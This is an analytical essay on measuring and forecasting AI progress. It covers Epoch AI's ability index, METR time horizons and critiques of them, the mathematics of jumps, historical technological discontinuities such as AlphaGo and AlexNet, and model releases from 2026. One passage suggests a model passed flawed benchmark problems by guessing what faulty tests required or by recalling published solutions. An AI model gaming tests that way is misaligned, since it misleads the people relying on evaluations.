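Epoch AI's index needs no human timings. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes, resembles the way examiners compare pupils who took different exams. The predicted score of a system on a benchmark is:

score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that is larger when the benchmark separates systems within a narrow range of ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

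The abilities, difficulties and slopes are unknown beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. The published version used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks.

Suppose all slopes are 1, and system Z scores 88% on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B. On the S-shaped curve, 88% means Z's ability is 2 units above A's difficulty, and 50% means it equals B's difficulty, so B is 2 units harder than A. If system X scores 73% on A, it is 1 unit above A, and if system Y scores 73% on B, it is 1 unit above B. Y is therefore 2 units more able than X, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. This comparison depends entirely on Z, so the method needs many systems that have each been tested on several benchmarks.

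The calculation uses no release dates, yet the ability of the leading systems rose roughly in a straight line over time. One number per system also explains most of the variation in scores, with an average of 81% on benchmarks with more than 40 results. That figure is slightly too high because the same results were used in the fit.

The remaining errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The researcher Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. One was close to the general ability score. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

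An AI system that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, so AI systems seem to have a general ability in a statistical sense. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares this to IQ, which works as a summary because human brains are broadly alike, as language models are. He expects that IQ and a general AI score would each summarise much less if people took the AI benchmarks and AI systems took the IQ tests. A general ability score therefore applies to the kind of system that developers build today, and might stop working if they built something very different.

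### Equal ratios of time are not equal gains

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's own data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which systems completed it. They then fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve could bend to follow the data but could never slope downward.

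The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

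Nguyen and Fithian guarded against fitting noise by dividing the tasks into five groups, keeping closely related tasks together, and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their two statistical models were more accurate than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the methods give nearly the same results, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

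Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's axis, the result was almost identical to METR's published curve, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Their corrected time horizons were visibly further from METR's curve.

This is because, in METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon is α/β, so if β is the same for every system, the logarithm is the system's ability in different units. Estimates of ability draw on every task a system attempts, so a flat stretch in one part of the range hardly affects them, but it does affect the conversion from ability into minutes. METR's chart may therefore show the growth in ability well but have some of the wrong minutes marked on its axis.

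The close match, with an R² of 0.996, is weaker confirmation than it appears. Both curves come from METR's tests, and Nguyen and Fithian chose the rescaling to make them match as closely as possible. Lewis observes that even the simple percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes gives very similar results, rising by about 6 percentage points with each doubling of the time horizon. When every system takes the same test, counting correct answers usually works almost as well as a sophisticated statistical model. All three curves would agree just as closely if METR had chosen unrepresentative tasks.

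Better evidence comes from comparing measures that use different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the ability score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The combined score evidently captures something that also matters on METR's tasks, and does so better than a typical single benchmark.

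### Where human time is a poor guide

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to self-driving cars. Human time predicted success well in competitive programming, but related quantities predicted it poorly elsewhere. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long, and still answered 67% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Video length is a poor substitute for human working time, though, since a person can skip to the relevant part. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

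The relationship between how long a task takes people and how well a system does on it can also weaken as systems improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time people needed seemed to predict the results of the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a system does about as well on the questions that take people longest as on the quickest ones, nobody can reliably estimate the task length, in human time, at which it would succeed half the time.

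Even where the method works, time horizons vary greatly between domains. In early 2025, those for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes a benchmark of simple computer tasks on which people scored about 73%, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Those scores are out of date, but they show why a time horizon needs to be stated for a specific domain.

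Mertens and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do, choosing ones that AI could address largely through text. They collected answers from 41 language models and asked people with relevant job experience whether a manager would accept them without edits. The acceptance rate was 60% overall, and it was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. In 11 of the 22 job families, including legal work and most healthcare, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between task length and acceptance.

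METR considers a time horizon meaningless on a benchmark if most systems have a slope (β) below 0.25. The equivalent figure in the data of Mertens and colleagues is about 0.08. When they fitted their own equation to METR's data, the slope was four times as steep as on their workplace tasks. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks made little difference to this gap, and inaccurate reports of working time could explain it only if the typical error were more than fivefold.

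However, the study's design may have made long tasks easier. Every prompt had to contain all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Much of the difficulty in a week's work comes from finding information, handling many files and correcting earlier mistakes, and a self-contained question leaves most of that out. The flat slope is therefore good evidence about written answers but weaker evidence about whole jobs.

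A flat slope, meaning that success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, can also make a modest rise in success rate imply a very large increase in the length of tasks models can handle. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, an increase of 0.44 in the log odds. Dividing by the slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length gives 1.6 powers of ten, so the models could handle tasks about 40 times as long at the same success rate. With the slope of 1.08 from METR's data, the tasks would be only two and a half times as long. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

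The researchers also found that newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones, and by similar amounts in most job families. This pattern does not depend on converting ability into time. The researchers did not choose the tasks to separate one AI system from another, as benchmark designers often do. But they excluded tasks on which AI seemed unlikely to save time, so the finding may not extend to work that AI cannot yet help with.

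### What the regularity belongs to

Lewis argues that no existing measure can show how much better one AI system is than another. A higher score usually indicates a more able system, but equal differences in score need not mean equal differences in ability. His example is Anthropic's Claude Opus, whose time horizon rose from 293 minutes in version 4.5 to 719 minutes in version 4.6. If minutes measured ability directly, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it was a large but plausible step of about 1.3 doublings.

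Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale. In the formula that links Epoch AI's ability score to the time horizon, each extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so linear growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis suggests that the exponential may reflect how people work, because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. That time also varies between people. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a certain kind of worker.

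The choice of tasks can affect how fast progress appears to be. Both measures show faster growth from 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time. He estimates that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so the same improvement in ability raises their scores more. METR's task set combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and its trend bends near the point where the two groups meet. Both measures might therefore share a distortion, in which case their agreement would not confirm that progress sped up.

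Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because reasoning models may really have improved faster and the statistics may have handled the new benchmarks correctly. But he also notes that if someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed, its time horizon *falls* by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Because the measure can fall when performance improves, it is too crude to establish small differences between systems or slight bends in the trend.

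Newer systems have still done better on METR's software tasks, Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks and the workplace tasks of Mertens and colleagues. Changing the scale cannot alter how the systems rank, so this broad improvement comes from the systems themselves. The exact speed of improvement depends heavily on which tasks researchers include, and Epoch AI's trend is a straight line while METR's is exponential because they use different scales.

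A forecaster can therefore predict when AI systems will reach a given score on a test without knowing whether equal gains in score represent equal gains in ability. But to extend a trend, the forecaster needs a scale on which yearly changes have been reasonably stable. For example, if the logarithm of the time horizon follows a random walk with constant drift, the horizon in minutes does not.

Neither METR nor Epoch AI uses release dates when estimating ability, so nothing in their calculations forces the results into a smooth line over time. Anyone can straighten a rising curve by stretching its axis in the right places, so the trend would be suspect if either group had adjusted its scale until progress looked steady.

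## Whether progress comes in small steps or rare jumps

A smooth record of AI ability doesn't prove that progress came in many small steps. Nearly all modern language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and reasoning models rely on a kind of training that became common only around 2024. Someone who thinks a few such insights account for most progress can agree that progress is random and still distrust a trend fitted to past results, because the next insight might come in a month or in thirty years. How wide a range a forecast should give depends on how large the insights are and how often they occur.

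### The mathematics of jumps

A jump process is a model in which progress arrives in sudden steps of random size at random times. Suppose that jumps arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, and that their sizes have mean a and variance s². Over t years, the forecaster expects λt jumps and a total gain of λat. The variance of the total is:

λt(s² + a²)

The s² term comes from uncertainty about the size of each jump, and the a² term from uncertainty about how many jumps there will be. When jumps arrive independently, the variance of their number equals its mean, λt, and each extra or missing jump changes the total by about a, so the a² term would remain even if every jump were the same size.

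Two technologies can both gain 1 unit a year on average even if one makes ten small advances a year and the other makes one large advance every four years.

| | Many small jumps | Few large jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps per year (λ) | 10 | 0.25 |
| Mean size (a) | 0.1 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of size (s) | 0.05 | 2 |
| Expected gain over nine years | 9 | 9 |
| Standard deviation of that gain | 1.1 | 6.7 |
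| Chance of no jump in nine years | practically zero | 11% |

The second forecast is more than six times as wide as the first, although the expected gain is the same. Large jumps still average out, but very slowly. The second technology would need 360 years to become as predictable, relative to its expected gain, as the first is over nine years.

Rare jumps also make their average rate hard to estimate. If a forecaster has seen three large jumps in nine years, the 95% range for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 jumps per nine years. A forecaster who starts in a quiet stretch will do worse, because a record with neither progress nor noise seems to justify a confident forecast of stagnation. This difficulty is a better argument against trend forecasting than the claim that insights are random, because it explains why the past might reveal so little about the odds of another jump.

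### What follows a lucky advance

When a system is far better than anyone expected, a forecaster again has to decide whether progress is closer to a fixed trend or a random walk. If it follows a trend, computing power, funding and the general state of the field determine roughly what is possible at each date. A lucky early advance then brings forward gains that would have come anyway, and progress slows afterwards. If it is closer to a random walk, there is no underlying trend to return to, so advances accumulate.

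Suppose a measure stands at 10 and usually gains 1 unit a year, and a new system suddenly scores 13. If progress tends to return to its trend, the forecaster should still expect about 20 in ten years, which leaves only 7 more units to gain in that decade. If advances accumulate, the forecaster should expect 23, and the measure should reach 20 three years sooner than it would have without the jump. A third possibility is that the stock of available advances is limited and each discovery leaves fewer to find.

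Both accounts probably apply to AI. A better training method adds a lasting gain, but a company that gets ahead by spending next year's computing budget this year only gets a gain sooner.

### If an essential insight is missing

Some sceptics think that AGI needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet, and that trends in today's test scores therefore cannot help predict when it will arrive. They argue that the only forecast anyone can justify is a constant chance of arrival each year, because nobody can tell how close researchers are to the missing idea, and ten years of failed search bring them no closer to it.

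If the insight has a chance p of arriving each year, the probability that it is still missing after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. With p at 5%, the average wait is 20 years and the median is 13.5. The insight has a 10% chance of arriving within about two years and a 10% chance of taking more than 45. If it hasn't arrived after a decade, the median remaining wait is still 13.5 years.

AGI could still be close. If the chance of the necessary insight is the same every year, the most probable single year for it is always the next one, because in any later year it may already have arrived. A yearly chance of 5% gives a 40% chance within ten years. Tsvi argues in the written dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that AGI isn't extremely likely to come in less than ten years. The constant-chance model supports this unless the yearly chance is very high, since reaching 90% within a decade takes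 about 21% a year. But the model gives just as little support for being sure that AGI is fifty years away.

A constant chance per year is also hard to justify if research effort is growing. More people searching with better equipment should raise the yearly chance, even if the chance per unit of effort stays the same. At a constant 2% a year, the median wait is about 34 years. If the chance starts at 2% but grows in proportion to research effort, and that effort doubles every five years, the median falls to about 13 years.

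No one knows the right value of p either, and failure is evidence about it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, which averages 5.5%. After twenty years without success, 10% looks much less plausible, and the average falls to about 2.2%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a forecast that allows for both effects. It related the chance of AGI to the time, researchers and computing power that had gone into the search, and lowered the estimate because AGI had not appeared by the end of 2020.

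The premise that something essential is missing needs its own evidence. Landgrebe and Smith thought that open-ended conversation was beyond existing methods, yet developers achieved most of it by training larger networks. A forecaster who is unsure whether something is missing can give some weight to each possibility. The resulting forecast has much of its probability near the dates that current trends suggest, and a long tail in case those trends stall.

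### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, searched the histories of 38 technological measures for sudden jumps. It expressed the size of each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than 100 years on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

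In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that 32% of the measures of technological progress studied had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The researchers had looked for measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, so that share is at most an upper bound for technology in general. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a measure and occurred about once per thousand years of its history. At that rate, a single measure would have about a 1% chance of such a jump during a ten-year forecast. The chance is probably higher for modern technology, because most of the jumps in the survey date from after 1800.

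Whether progress appears to jump depends a great deal on what is measured. For about a thousand years, explosives had ranged from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Yet they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was far faster than a ship for a short message, but a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Of the measures AI Impacts examined, 16 were features of products, such as the size of ships, and averaged two large jumps each. Six measured how well a product did its main job, and none had a large jump. General ability scores for AI seem closer to the second group, though six measures is a small sample.

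Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace calculates that it was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and compared with that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

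Some jumps result from steady progress that the measure being tracked leaves out. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could cover about 1,600 miles. When two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by following the Atlantic record alone. AI may produce similar jumps in any task where a system is useless until it reaches a minimum level of reliability.

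The survey also gives some evidence about what follows a large advance. Of the 38 measures, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Often, progress became faster. A new superconducting material in 1987 raised the temperature at which superconductors work by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, and the rate of improvement went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. By contrast, it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, and nearly four thousand to build higher than the tallest pyramid. The superconductor may have led to faster progress because it belonged to a new class of materials that other researchers could explore, whereas the ship and the pyramids depended on heavy spending. Grace describes the link between jumps and growth rates as a quick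 observation that needs checking.

### Chess, Go and image recognition

Chess has one of the longest consistent records of any AI ability. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard machines. From 1984 to 2018, the top program's rating rose in nearly a straight line. The largest departure was a jump in 2008 that equalled four years of normal progress. srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, links the jump to faster hardware. AI Impacts attributes it partly to a strong new program, Rybka 3, because other rating lists jumped at about the same time without changing their machines. Part of the jump therefore came from a change in the testing conditions.

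Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) uses the straight line to argue that exponential growth in computer speed and better algorithms can yield much slower growth in performance. Readers objected that a steady rise in rating might represent exponential improvement, which again raises the problem of scale. They also pointed out that the graph left out AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that had learned chess by playing against itself.

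AlphaZero's approach to chess did not leave the older one behind for long, although it had looked like the sort of insight that breaks a trend. By November 2024, according to Adrien (2024), the Swedish rating list gave 3,586 points to Stockfish, which relies mainly on searching through moves, and 3,582 to LC0, a neural-network program of the same kind as AlphaZero. By the Elo formula, a gap of 4 points gives the stronger program an expected score of 50.6%. The new idea evidently helped, and Stockfish's developers had themselves added a small neural network in 2020.

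Go better supports the view that progress comes in jumps. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and the world-class professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The best earlier programs played at a high amateur level, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of them, had thought a win over top professionals was about ten years away.

*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), written just before the Lee match, argues that much of the jump came from hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while few earlier programs seem to have used more than about 36 ordinary ones. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than its best rivals. In DeepMind's tests, more hardware raised its rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, and a player with an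 800-point advantage has an expected score of 99%. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than earlier Go teams.

The result was less surprising to people who had extended the trend. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita projected that programs would overtake the best human players in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed for a while, so a forecaster who extended the trend in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

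Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson in a passage quoted on Issa Rice's wiki, in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He argues that AlphaGo contained very little innovation over earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go ability, so gradual progress in methods does not guarantee gradual progress in performance. This is compatible with Brundage's account. AlphaGo would have surprised someone who tracked the strength of existing Go programs more than someone who had asked what those programs could do with a large company's money. Such jumps require a gap between what people have tried and what they could afford to try. That gap has probably narrowed for general AI systems, on which the largest companies already spend enormous sums, but it may still be wide in neglected specialities.

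Image recognition jumped in 2012. In the annual ImageNet competition, programs label photographs, and every entry in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25% of the labels wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while the other teams stayed above 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equalled three years of earlier progress if progress is measured by the error rate, four if by its logarithm and six if by its reciprocal. The competition had only two years of history, too little to show which measure is right.

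Progress after AlexNet looks more like accumulation than like a gain brought forward. With extra training data, AlexNet's error was 15.3%, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports that another network reached 4.5% in 2015, a fall of about a third each year. The central idea was also more than a decade older than the jump. Yann LeCun and colleagues had published LeNet, a network of the same general type, by 1998, but it took large collections of labelled images and cheap graphics processors to show what such networks could do. A jump in scores therefore need not mean that someone has just had an important insight.

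Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, also affected fields differently. srconstantin found a jump in speech recognition but no clear departure from the trend in language processing, where the big gains came later. Because the jumps came at different times, average progress across fields would have been smoother than progress in any one field.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods called AI winters. The first followed the mathematician James Lighthill's scathing 1973 review of the field for the British government's science research council, and cuts by the US Defense Department's research agency at about the same time. The second began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and lasted into the 1990s as companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules.

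A simple jump process assumes a constant λ, so it doesn't account for AI winters. If advances depend on funding, λ rises and falls with it, and the number of advances becomes harder to predict. Suppose advances arrive at 2 a year in a boom and 0.5 a year in a winter, and the coming decade is equally likely to be either. The expected number is 12.5. If advances came at a known, constant rate of 1.25 a year, the standard deviation would be 3.5, but not knowing which kind of decade is coming raises it to 8.3. Most of the uncertainty would then come from money and confidence rather than the timing of ideas.

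Ability did not always fall when funding did, though. The best computer chess rating kept rising at its usual pace through the second winter, probably because chess programmers depended little on government grants and benefited from faster home computers. Researchers also kept developing neural networks during those years. The winters are therefore good evidence that investment is unstable, but weaker evidence that ability advances unevenly. A longer funding collapse today might do more damage, because leading models now cost so much to train.

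### A model of record improvements

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, set out the model behind Epoch AI's work on speedrunning. They wanted to know how large the next improvement in a record will be, given that improvements tend to shrink. In their model, the size of the t-th improvement is:

A × tᵝ × eᵋ

Here A is the typical size of the first improvement, β is a negative number that sets how fast later improvements shrink, and ε is random noise with a bell-curve distribution. For speedrunning, size means the change in the logarithm of the record time. For machine learning, it means the change in the log odds of an error, a scale on which going from 2% to 1% is a much larger change than going from 51% to 50%. Each game or benchmark has its own A, but the model assumes that these values come from a common distribution, so data from other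 series help estimate A for a series with only three or four records.

In the speedrunning test, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each of 25 categories and predicted the size of the 1,481 improvements that followed. The model's average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. For machine learning, they used published results up to November 2021 and held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks for testing. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement.

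Those comparisons favour the model because every case in them was an improvement, so a forecast of no improvement was bound to be wrong. A fairer test was to predict what a speedrunning record would be in eight weeks, when it might not have changed. The model needed an extra component to predict the timing of records, but its error was still lower, at 3.17% against 3.99% for the forecast of no improvement, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Erdil and Sevilla did not run an equivalent test for AI benchmarks.

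The noise in the model has a standard deviation of about 1, so the top of the 95% range for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. About one improvement in fifty should therefore be a large jump, roughly ten times the recent size. The actual errors were consistent with this, since around 2% of the forecasts were off by a factor of more than seven.

If improvements vary in size as much as they did on the AI benchmarks, but without the gradual shrinkage, the largest 2% account for about 16% of all progress and the largest 10% for about 42%. Progress of this kind falls between a steady accumulation of similar steps and a few great leaps. How unpredictable it looks depends mainly on how many advances contribute to the measure. With ten advances a year averaging 0.1 units each, the standard deviation of the nine-year gain is 1.7 units, not far above the 1.1 in the table. With one advance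 a year averaging 1 unit, it is 5.4. A single benchmark is closer to the second case, and an index that combines dozens of benchmarks should be closer to the first, provided that the same few advances don't drive all of them.

The paper also rules out a simple model of progress as luck, in which researchers make random attempts at a constant rate, all with the same odds of reaching a given result. A record in the top 10% of attempts would take ten tries on average to beat, and its successor, typically in the top 5%, would take twenty. The gaps between records would keep growing exponentially. In the data for both speedrunning and AI, the gaps stay about the same or grow slowly, so something other than chance sustains the rate of progress. Either the number of attempts rises very fast, or people learn from earlier attempts and make better ones.

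The model's main weakness is that it treats each shock as independent. In a few of the 25 speedrunning categories, progress was slow and then suddenly sped up. Erdil and Sevilla left these structural breaks out of the model because there were too few to study, and no category seemed to have more than one. In Grace's survey, large jumps and changes in the growth rate usually occurred together. A model that includes the jump but not the faster growth afterwards will underestimate how much progress can follow a breakthrough.

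### Two cases from 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier, had scored 80.8%. The failure rate had fallen by about two-thirds, and forecasters debated whether this was a jump.

By one informal estimate, the two scores correspond to time horizons of 6 and 34 hours. At the doubling time of 4.3 months that METR had found for recent models, the horizon should have grown from 6 hours to only about 8 in 61 days. If that estimate is right, Mythos Preview is nearly nine months ahead of the trend.

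There are good reasons to doubt this result. The conversion gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 6 hours, half of the 12 that METR measured directly. Near the top of a percentage scale, a small change in score makes a very large difference to the estimated horizon, and nobody knows the highest score an honest solver could reach. OpenAI had found serious flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that fails only 6.1% of the 500 must have passed at least 50 of those 82, perhaps by guessing what a faulty test required or by remembering the published solution. A rival estimate, which compared the two models at 80% reliability using the harder SWE-bench Pro, gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 2.5 to 4 hours, while the first method gave 11. METR's own tests would be of little help in resolving this, because they are unreliable at such long horizons.

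Some participants thought a jump was unsurprising because Mythos Preview seemed to be much larger than its predecessors. Others replied that if size were the explanation, Opus 4.6, which was not unusually large, should have fallen below the trend, and it had not. If size does explain the gain, Mythos Preview resembles AlphaGo, in that a sudden increase in resources produced much of an improvement that might otherwise be credited to an insight.

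Even a nine-month lead would fall far below the historical survey's ten-year threshold. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a ten-year jump would mean about 28 doublings at once. A jump can therefore be too small for the survey to include and still make a forecast for the following year badly wrong.

Measurement error can also look like a jump. Epoch AI's *eci frontier trend* lists the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index among models without step-by-step reasoning. Between March 2023 and September 2024, the record rose from 126.2 to 132.7 in five steps of 0.3 to 2.7 points. For almost a year the record barely rose above GPT-4's score, and then nearly all the gain came within seven months. The range given for GPT-4's score alone, about 121 to 130, is wider than the whole gain, so the apparent stall and burst could be measurement error.

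Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. That explanation is plausible and fits the history of AlphaGo, but outsiders can't check an internal index, and a company that assures regulators of its safety has some reason to prefer an undramatic explanation.

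Outside tests suggest that the jump was mostly relative to Google's own earlier models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 53 points on its intelligence index, 23 more than Google's previous full-sized model, released more than seven months earlier. That score only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, equal to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and below the two leaders. Because Argon did not set a new record on either index, a forecaster tracking the best model from any company would have recorded no progress from its release, despite the large gain for Google.

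Google's next few models should help show what kind of advance Argon was. If the company only brought forward spending it would have made anyway, its index should return to the old trend line. If the extra investment continues or its researchers found better methods, the index should carry on from the higher level.

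## How far ahead a fitted trend can be trusted

METR's time-horizon series has more than one trend, so whether a new model is "ahead of the trend" depends on which one is used. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the leading AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision with more tasks, gave almost the same rate for the whole period but a much faster one for recent years. The table gives METR's doubling times, with any published confidence ranges in brackets.

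| Systems included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although most of the systems were the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the fitted line starts lower, ends higher and is therefore steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

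Some of the faster growth since 2023 may also come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, since GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth in 2025, which was entirely above that range. Horizons rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every 113 days.

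The slope of METR's trend line is more reliable than its height. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every task's length by the same proportion shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to faster workers. If it did, METR has understated the length of those tasks and therefore the slope.

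### Three years at different rates

Small differences in the doubling time have large effects because an exponential forecast compounds them. The table gives the factor by which the horizon would grow at each of METR's revised rates.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 1.9 | 3.6 | 48 |
| 130.8 days | 2.6 | 6.9 | 330 |
| 88.6 days | 4.2 | 17 | 5,300 |

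Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Three more years of growth would extend it to about six weeks, eleven months or fourteen years of full-time human work, depending on the year in which the fitted trend starts. Even if 2023 is the right starting point, the range is wide, because METR's confidence range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time implies growth of anywhere from 110-fold to 1,200-fold over the three years.

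Forecasts of dates are less sensitive to the doubling time. Going from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about five doublings, so the horizon would reach a month in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027, a span of about a year and a half. The ratio between two waiting times equals the ratio between the doubling times, however distant the target, whereas the gap between two forecasts of the horizon's length keeps widening. The trend can therefore give a usable estimate of when AI will reach a given horizon, even though it is nearly useless for predicting how long the horizon will be in 2028.

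The faster rates also come from shorter records. The rate since 2024 is based on about two years of systems. As with technology costs, once a forecast reaches further ahead than the length of the record behind it, most of the expected error comes from misjudging the drift. Choosing 2024 as the start because progress looked faster from then on makes the estimate even less reliable, since a lucky run of releases would look the same.

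### How the 2025 trend fared in 2026

A forecaster in early 2025 who extended the long-run trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon would have expected a horizon of about 3.4 hours in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The forecast was too low by a factor of three and a half and fell below that range. Uncertainty in the starting estimate could explain part of the miss. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was near the top of its own range, at 106 minutes, the same trend would give 6 hours, which is within the range for Opus 4.6.

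Forecasters who noticed the faster pace did better. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, against 185 days for 2024 and 210 historically. Extending 135-day doubling from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes gives 5.8 hours for February 2026, about half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. METR later changed its tasks, which raised its GPT-5 estimate to 3 hours and 34 minutes. Starting from that figure, the forecast would have been 9.1 hours, so the change of tasks accounts for more than half of the miss, measured in doublings.

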